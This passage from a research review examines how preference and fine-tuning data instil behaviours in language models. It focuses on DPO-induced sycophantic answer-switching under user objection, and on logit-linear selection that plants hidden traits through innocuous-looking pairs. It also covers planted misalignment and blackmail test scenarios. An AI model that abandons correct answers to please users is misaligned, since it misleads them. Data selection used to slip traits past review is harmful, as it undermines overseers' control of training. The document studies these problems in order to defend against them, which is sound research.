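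*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) gives a less encouraging result from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. There, difficulty determines how often a problem contributes to training. With GRPO and eight attempts per problem, a problem that the model solves with probability p produces a gradient only if some attempts succeed and others fail, which has probability

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

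The chance that eight attempts at a problem include both a success and a failure is 99% for a problem solved half the time and 8% for one solved once in a hundred attempts. The study compared five ways of removing problems by difficulty, with five training runs for each. One removed 5.5 times as much training signal as another, but the resulting models differed by 0.25 points on one test and 0.01 on the other. The amount of signal a set of problems provides did not predict the effect of removing it.

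A similar experiment on preference pairs could settle how much difficulty predicts. Take 25,000 pairs and divide them into 20 groups, using five levels of difficulty and four kinds of content, such as dangerous requests or mathematics. Remove one group at a time, retrain from the SFT checkpoint, and measure several targets, including win rate, harmful compliance and sycophancy. Then fit a line for each target T:

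effect of group k on T = a_T + b_T · difficulty of group k + error

The share of variation the line explains, after allowing for noise between runs, would show how well difficulty predicts that target. Each level of difficulty contains four groups, so the experiment would also show whether equally hard pairs can have opposite effects. The analysis should account for the quality of the chosen responses, which Pan and colleagues found matters more than the gap between the two responses.

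*LoRIF* (2026), which presents a more scalable attribution method, shows how to reduce the noise. Its experiment trained GPT-2 small on the full data and then with each of 50 examples removed in turn, repeating this with 50 seeds for a total of 2,550 runs. Each run without an example used the same seed as a run with it, and the example's batch shrank from eight examples to seven, so all the later batches stayed the same.

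Groups of about 1,250 pairs should need fewer repetitions than single examples. Ten seeds would require 210 runs, or about eight days on eight GPUs at the speed of Tulu 3's 8-billion-parameter DPO training, plus evaluation time. If b_T had the same sign for every target, developers could prune by difficulty with more confidence. If removing hard pairs raised both the win rate and harmful compliance, developers would need to score pairs separately for each behavior they care about.

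## Behaviors that no small set of examples explains

Scoring pairs one at a time helps only if some pairs contribute much more to a behavior than others. This was true in OLMo 2, where removing 8% of the pairs eliminated most of the harmful compliance. Other behaviors have persisted through every attempt to filter them out. The best-documented case in preference data is a form of sycophancy.

### Sycophancy without sycophantic pairs

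*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. In the test, the model answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, the user objects without suggesting another answer, and the model replies with a single letter. The 11 objections range from "Are you sure?" to a claim that research proves the answer wrong. The test uses 1,000 questions that all 49 models in the study answer correctly before the objection. The sycophancy rate is the share of second answers that switch to a wrong option, averaged over the 11 objections.

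The 7-billion-parameter instruction-following Olmo 3 model had a rate of 12% after supervised fine-tuning, 32% after DPO, and about 33% after the final reinforcement learning stage. The rate varied widely with the wording of the objection. Before DPO, it was zero for one objection and 65% for another. DPO raised it for ten of the eleven objections.

The preference pairs come from Dolci Instruct DPO, and almost none of them resemble the test. Only 4% contain more than one turn. Out of about 260,000 conversations, a keyword search followed by an automated check found 11 in which the user corrects a fact. In all 11, both responses make the requested change, and the chosen one is simply better written.

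The model might instead have learned a general habit of agreeing. To check this, Blank and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 rate how strongly each response endorsed the user's view, with the chosen and rejected labels hidden. Chosen and rejected responses had nearly equal average ratings. When the user was wrong and only one response agreed, the agreeing response was chosen 10.6% of the time. On the surface, then, the dataset should train a model to correct its users.

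### What the student learns from its teachers

About half of the dataset is 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. In most of the rest, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse responses from a pool of 23 models. DPO on only the pairs GPT-4.1 judged produced a sycophancy rate of 21%, while DPO on only the Qwen pairs produced 35% (38% in the paper's appendix). Qwen3 32B switches answers on 13.6% of the test and Qwen3 0.6B on 0.6%, so the trained model may have learned this difference between the two Qwen models.

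There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose model C writes every chosen response and model R every rejected one. Given two responses, y₁ and y₂, the probability that y₁ is the chosen one is

p_C(y₁) p_R(y₂) / [ p_C(y₁) p_R(y₂) + p_C(y₂) p_R(y₁) ] = σ( ln[ p_C(y₁) / p_R(y₁) ] − ln[ p_C(y₂) / p_R(y₂) ] )

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with a reward of ln(p_C/p_R). DPO therefore rewards whatever C is more likely to write than R, including habits that have nothing to do with quality. Blank and colleagues approximate the reward for giving in to an objection as ln(s_C/s_R), where s_C and s_R are the teachers' sycophancy rates. It is about 3.1 for the two Qwen models. The formula covers only the kinds of prompt in the training data, where users almost never object, so finding out whether the reward carries over to prompts where they do takes an experiment.

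Blank and colleagues had nine models from three families write new responses to the prompts of the Qwen pairs. They then trained 15 more students, each on a different pair of teachers from the same family. The log-ratio of the teachers' rates predicted the student's rate with an R² of 0.76. Here are eight of the teacher pairs, with each student's accuracy on the full MMLU test:

| Chosen teacher / rejected teacher | Teachers' sycophancy rates | Student's sycophancy rate | Student's MMLU accuracy |
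|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B / 0.6B | 13.6% / 0.6% | 38.1% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B / 32B | 0.6% / 13.6% | 0.6% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3 14B / 4B | 5.3% / 6.7% | 24.5% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3 4B / 14B | 6.7% / 5.3% | 6.6% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B / Llama 3.2 1B | 44.9% / 24.2% | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B / Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2% / 44.9% | 5.1% | 53.8% |
| OLMo 2 32B / 7B | 27.1% / 46.4% | 11.9% | 57.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B / 32B | 46.4% / 27.1% | 17.9% | 55.2% |

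Reversing the labels of the original Qwen pairs, without changing the text, has the most striking effect. The student's rate falls to 0.6%, well below where it started. But this isn't a usable fix, because the student also learns to write like a much weaker model. Its MMLU accuracy falls too, partly because the test cuts off long-winded answers before they reach a letter.

These results show that the choice of teachers controls the student's sycophancy, but it is less clear whether the student learns the teachers' own sycophancy. Larger teachers were often more sycophantic, so the effects of size and sycophancy are hard to separate. In a fit to the rates in the paper's appendix, the log-ratio of the teachers' sizes gives an R² of about 0.82, slightly better than the log-ratio of their sycophancy. Without the six pairs that include Qwen3 0.6B, the R² for sycophancy is only about 0.18. The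 Qwen3 14B and 4B results also favor size, because the two models are almost equally sycophantic, yet the student's rate is 24.5% or 6.6% depending on which of them wrote the chosen responses. The OLMo 2 results favor sycophancy, because the smaller teacher is more sycophantic and choosing its responses gave the student a higher rate.

Blank and colleagues also tried six objections that name a specific wrong option. On those, Qwen3 0.6B switches 59% of the time and Qwen3 32B 54%, so the small model mostly repeats its answer only when told that it is wrong without being given an alternative. The Olmo model switches about 97% of the time on these objections both before and after DPO. The increase from 12% to 32% is therefore real but specific to users who object without offering an alternative. It could partly reflect a greater tendency to reconsider, which larger models have. The test counts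 reconsidering as an error because every first answer is right.

The effect also appears with Tulu 3 8B. The official model's DPO used only pairs that a judge chose from many models' responses, and its sycophancy rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept Tulu's prompts but had the two Qwen models write the responses, the rate rose to 27.0%.

Blank and colleagues also found the increase with six objectives other than DPO that learn from chosen and rejected responses, with rates from 32% to 45%. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone raised the rate to 21%, less than half of DPO's increase. The contrast with the rejected responses evidently matters, though imitating the chosen ones accounts for part of the change.

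### Searching for the pairs that matter

Blank and colleagues used Goodfire's probe method, which had worked on OLMo 2, and built the behavior vector from their own two-turn test. Removing up to 60,000 of the top-ranked pairs, nearly a quarter of the dataset, did little to reduce sycophancy.

Training on random subsets of the Qwen pairs helps to explain why:

| Random Qwen pairs | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
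|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's sycophancy rate | 14.3% | 17.9% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 33.0% |

Even if all 60,000 removed pairs had been Qwen pairs, 65,000 would have remained, enough for a rate of nearly 30% if they were typical. Blank and colleagues treat the smooth growth as further evidence that the signal is diffuse, but this evidence is weak because a random tenth of a dataset also contains about a tenth of its potent pairs, even if there are few of them.

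A better test is to look for pairs that are stronger than average. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, introduced a method for this called logit-linear selection. It starts from a system prompt s that describes a behavior, and measures how much that prompt increases a model's preference for the chosen response:

w = [ log π(y_c|x, s) − log π(y_r|x, s) ] − [ log π(y_c|x) − log π(y_r|x) ]

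Suppose a model without the system prompt gives the two responses log-probabilities of −40 and −42, a difference of 2. With the prompt they become −39.5 and −42.3, a difference of 2.8. The pair's score is the increase, 0.8. Training a model on the highest-scoring pairs, without the system prompt, can make it act as if the prompt were there. Aden-Ali and colleagues selected pairs using a system prompt that instructed the model to answer in Spanish. The dataset contained no Spanish, but the trained model answered in Spanish. The selected pairs also work on models from other families.

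The explanation rests on an empirical regularity. A language model's log-probabilities are approximately an inner product of two vectors, one for the system prompt and one for the prompt and response together:

log π(y|x, s) ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(x, y)⟩

Vectors with around 10,000 dimensions are enough for a good approximation. Writing ∅ for an empty system prompt, the score becomes

w ≈ ⟨ φ(s) − φ(∅), ψ(x, y_c) − ψ(x, y_r) ⟩

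The left-hand vector is the direction of the behavior, and the right-hand vector is the direction the pair pushes the model. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, add the working hypothesis that during training the ψ vectors stay fixed and the model's default φ(∅) moves along the sum of the training examples' vectors. A pair about tax law can then have a small positive score for "answer in Spanish", and thousands of such scores add up.

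A dataset can teach something that no single pair reveals. Suppose each pair's push along some direction averages 0.02, with a standard deviation of 1. Any one pair is almost as likely to push backward as forward. The total for 100 pairs is 2, give or take 10, which can't be distinguished from zero. For 25,000 pairs, the total is 500, give or take 158. Selection should work extremely well here, because the highest-scoring fifth of the pairs would average about 1.4 each, or 70 times the overall mean.

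Training on selected Qwen pairs increased answer switching little, if at all, compared with training on random pairs. Blank and colleagues tested 12 candidate system prompts and kept one telling the model to yield to social pressure, which raised the rate of switched answers on a separate set of questions from 22.6% to 38.6%. A prompt that called the model extremely sycophantic raised it by only 0.8 points. They scored the Qwen pairs with the Olmo SFT model and trained on the top 25,000. Across 12 combinations of training settings, the selected pairs gave rates at most 3 points higher than random pairs. With Olmo's own settings there was no difference, and removing the 25,000 pairs didn't reduce switching either.

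The same procedure did find a strong subset in Tulu 2.5, a collection of older preference datasets, so the system prompt and the scoring can work. The most likely explanation is that the Qwen pairs all push the model in much the same direction by a similar amount, since the same two teacher models wrote every pair. But the scoring used only the first 20 tokens of each response, so it would have missed any difference between the teachers that appears later.

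### Filtering data for supervised fine-tuning

Rosser and Lee found the same problem at an earlier stage of training, supervised fine-tuning, where each example has a single response and no second one to contrast it with. They started from Olmo 3 7B after mid-training, a late phase of pretraining that concentrates on mathematics, code and instructions. To make repeated training practical, they used LoRA and about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of Olmo's fine-tuning data for reasoning models.

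They picked seven behaviors that became more common during fine-tuning: bold formatting, presenting both sides, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, leaning toward the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while suggesting something else. For each behavior, they ranked the examples by a probe, activation differences, EK-FAC influence, and a language model's judgment. They then removed the top 10%, and later the top 25%, and retrained from the mid-trained model.

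Of the seven behaviors, only refusal responded clearly to targeted removal of examples. For the other six, targeted removal was generally no better than random removal. The most puzzling of these is the validation of feelings. Only about 0.2% of the examples contain "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern", so a 10% cut is large enough to include all of them, yet the model used such phrases just as often afterward.

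Removing the examples that the probe ranked highest for ethical frameworks sharply lowered that behavior, but the training run had failed. The resulting model scored like the mid-trained one on every other behavior too, and had hardly become an assistant. Measuring only the target behavior would have made the removal look successful.

Rosser and Lee also trained a model on coding problems alone. It still showed every behavior except refusal, although it used bold text and validated feelings less often than a model with ordinary fine-tuning. When they added the quarter of the full dataset that ranked highest for refusal, refusals returned. In another test, they removed the bold markers from the training data, and the model used bold as often as before. That result is strange enough to need independent replication.

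The planted test with risky financial advice, described earlier, shows that most of these methods can work. The table adds which examples each one removed:

| Method | Bad advice removed | Harmless examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.1% |
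| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.0% |
| True source labels | 6,000 | 0 | 0.0% |

EK-FAC barely beat random removal even in this easy case, so its failure on the seven behaviors is only weak evidence about the data. The failures of the probe and the judge are stronger evidence. Kowal and colleagues found a similar contrast by training on selected examples instead of removing them. In their mixtures of good and bad data, training on only the highest-scoring 10 to 20% of examples could make a model substantially more malicious than training on everything.

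The problem also occurs outside the Olmo family. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that filtering Gemini's fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. It examines traits such as negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that nearly every example teaches the behavior a little. Blank and colleagues' teacher experiments support this for sycophancy. The prompts stayed the same while the student's sycophancy rate went from 38% to 0.6%, so the cause must lie in the responses, but neither the judge nor the two ranking methods could trace it to any particular group of them.

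A second possibility is that the model could already behave this way, and fine-tuning only brought it out. In this view, the mid-trained model has learned to imitate many characters, including a typical AI assistant that uses bold headings and gives balanced answers. Any data that makes the model act like an assistant would bring out all of that character's behaviors. Rosser and Lee lean toward this account, and the coding experiment is good evidence for it, since programming solutions contain little about politics or feelings. The mid-trained model also behaved much more like the fine-tuned model when they counted only answers that would pass as an assistant's, or when they started its reasoning with "Okay". And when they gave both models the beginning of an answer that was about to show one of the behaviors, the mid-trained model usually continued it the same way the fine-tuned model did.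 The exceptions were refusal and the validation of feelings, which fine-tuning seems to have taught.

Olmo's mid-training data already includes material from Tulu 3. When Rosser and Lee started from a checkpoint before mid-training, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for the validation of feelings, as one would expect if mid-training had supplied the behavior. But their fine-tuned model was a weak assistant, giving usable answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published model. Its behaviors may have been less firmly learned than those of a fully trained model.

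The third explanation is that a small set of examples is responsible, but the methods can't find it. This is hard to rule out for sycophancy, because nobody knows what such an example would look like. It is less plausible for bold text, which a simple text search could find. Tests with planted data don't settle the question, because the planted bad financial advice is easy to recognize.

More than one of these accounts can be true, whether of different behaviors or of the same one. The assistant character alone can't explain Blank and colleagues' results, because reversed Qwen pairs and the original Tulu pairs are also assistant data, and both made models less sycophantic. A mixture of the first two accounts fits better. Training on 125,000 contrasts between a large model and a tiny one may push the student toward the habits of large, capable chatbots in general, which may include giving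 way to objections. This would also explain why the teachers' sizes predict the student's rate so well.

Research on models' values supports the idea of broad shifts. Sun and colleagues tracked the values of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through training and found that they changed most during supervised instruction fine-tuning and DPO, and little during reinforcement learning. Many values shifted together along a range from cautious to permissive. A random 1% of a dataset predicted the changes about as well as the whole dataset, so whatever caused them must have been present throughout the data. Its strength still varied, since DPO on the less safe half of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs made the model less safe than DPO on all of them. Selecting examples can therefore strengthen a behavior even when it is too widespread to remove by filtering.

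Gemini's behavior appears to come from a different source. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* attributes most safety-relevant properties to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, and cautions against extending this finding to other models. If the finding holds for a given model, anyone searching the preference pairs for the source of those properties would be looking in the wrong dataset.

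Training separately on equal numbers of Qwen pairs from each subject, such as code, mathematics and personal advice, could distinguish between the first and third explanations for sycophancy. If the sycophancy rate rises by a similar amount for every subject, the signal is spread throughout the data. If it rises much more for one subject, the ranking methods missed a concentration of the signal there.

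### Telling the two kinds of behavior apart

Researchers have had the most success tracing refusal and harmful compliance to training data. Both behaviors are visible in the training text, and models don't learn them from data on other subjects. For example, training on coding problems didn't change Olmo's refusal rate.

This suggests a quick check to run before attribution. Developers can train once on data that has no apparent connection to the behavior, then measure the behavior. If it appears anyway, removing the examples that mention it probably won't prevent it. They can also give the previous checkpoint the first few words of an answer to see whether the tendency was already there. Neither check is conclusive. Rosser and Lee's tests suggested that fine-tuning had taught the model to validate feelings, but filtering still didn't work.

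A single label such as "sycophancy" can cover behaviors that training affects differently. Goodfire expected DPO on the Dolci pairs to increase sycophancy but found roughly no change overall, apart from the praise for nonsensical physics questions. Blank and colleagues trained on the same dataset and saw sycophantic agreement more than double. The two studies used different models and tests. Blank and colleagues also cite work showing that flattery and agreement correspond to separate directions in a model's activations, so a dataset could increase one without the other.

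### What to change when pruning fails

For sycophantic agreement, the evidence favors changing which models write the responses. Blank and colleagues recommend using chosen and rejected responses from models with similar sycophancy rates, and suggest having a judge choose from a large pool as a practical way to get them. The judged half of the Dolci pairs still raised the rate from 12% to 21%, so this approach reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Among the single-teacher pairs, OLMo 2 32B with OLMo 2 7B left the rate at 11.9% and gave the same MMLU accuracy as the Qwen pair. However, MMLU accuracy changes little during DPO, so developers would still have to check that these pairs improve the model's answers as much as the Qwen pairs do. Testing a candidate teacher takes only 11,000 short exchanges.

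Another option is to keep the data and change the training. Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on planted traits, including overconfidence and conflict avoidance. They tried reward shaping, steering the model toward the trait during training, and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to show the trait. Steering and inoculation prompting reduce the pressure on the model to learn the trait as a general habit, because the steering or instruction already accounts for it. Both are removed after training. These methods reduced broad traits more reliably than deleting the individual tokens that expressed them.

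Inoculation and reward shaping may work less well on neutral pairs. Inoculation depends on an instruction that makes the chosen responses more likely relative to the rejected ones, and logit-linear selection uses this same change in relative likelihood as its score. Reward shaping needs a score that differs between the two responses, and Blank and colleagues' ratings of agreement hardly differed. A score based on activations might do better, but the probe's failure gives some reason for doubt.

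Developers can also teach the opposite behavior directly, with pairs in which the user objects to a correct answer and the chosen response politely stands by it. They also need pairs in which the user is right, or the model may learn to be stubborn. Blank and colleagues didn't test this approach, but the whole dataset has only 11 factual corrections, so a few thousand such pairs would be nearly all the model's direct evidence about how to respond to a correction.

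Developers could catch unwanted behaviors before training by checking whole datasets. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) searches for text that describes what a dataset teaches, instead of scoring its examples. It recovered prompts from preference data that logit-linear selection had picked for sycophancy or misalignment. Those datasets had a hidden trait by design, so the Qwen pairs would be a harder and more useful test.
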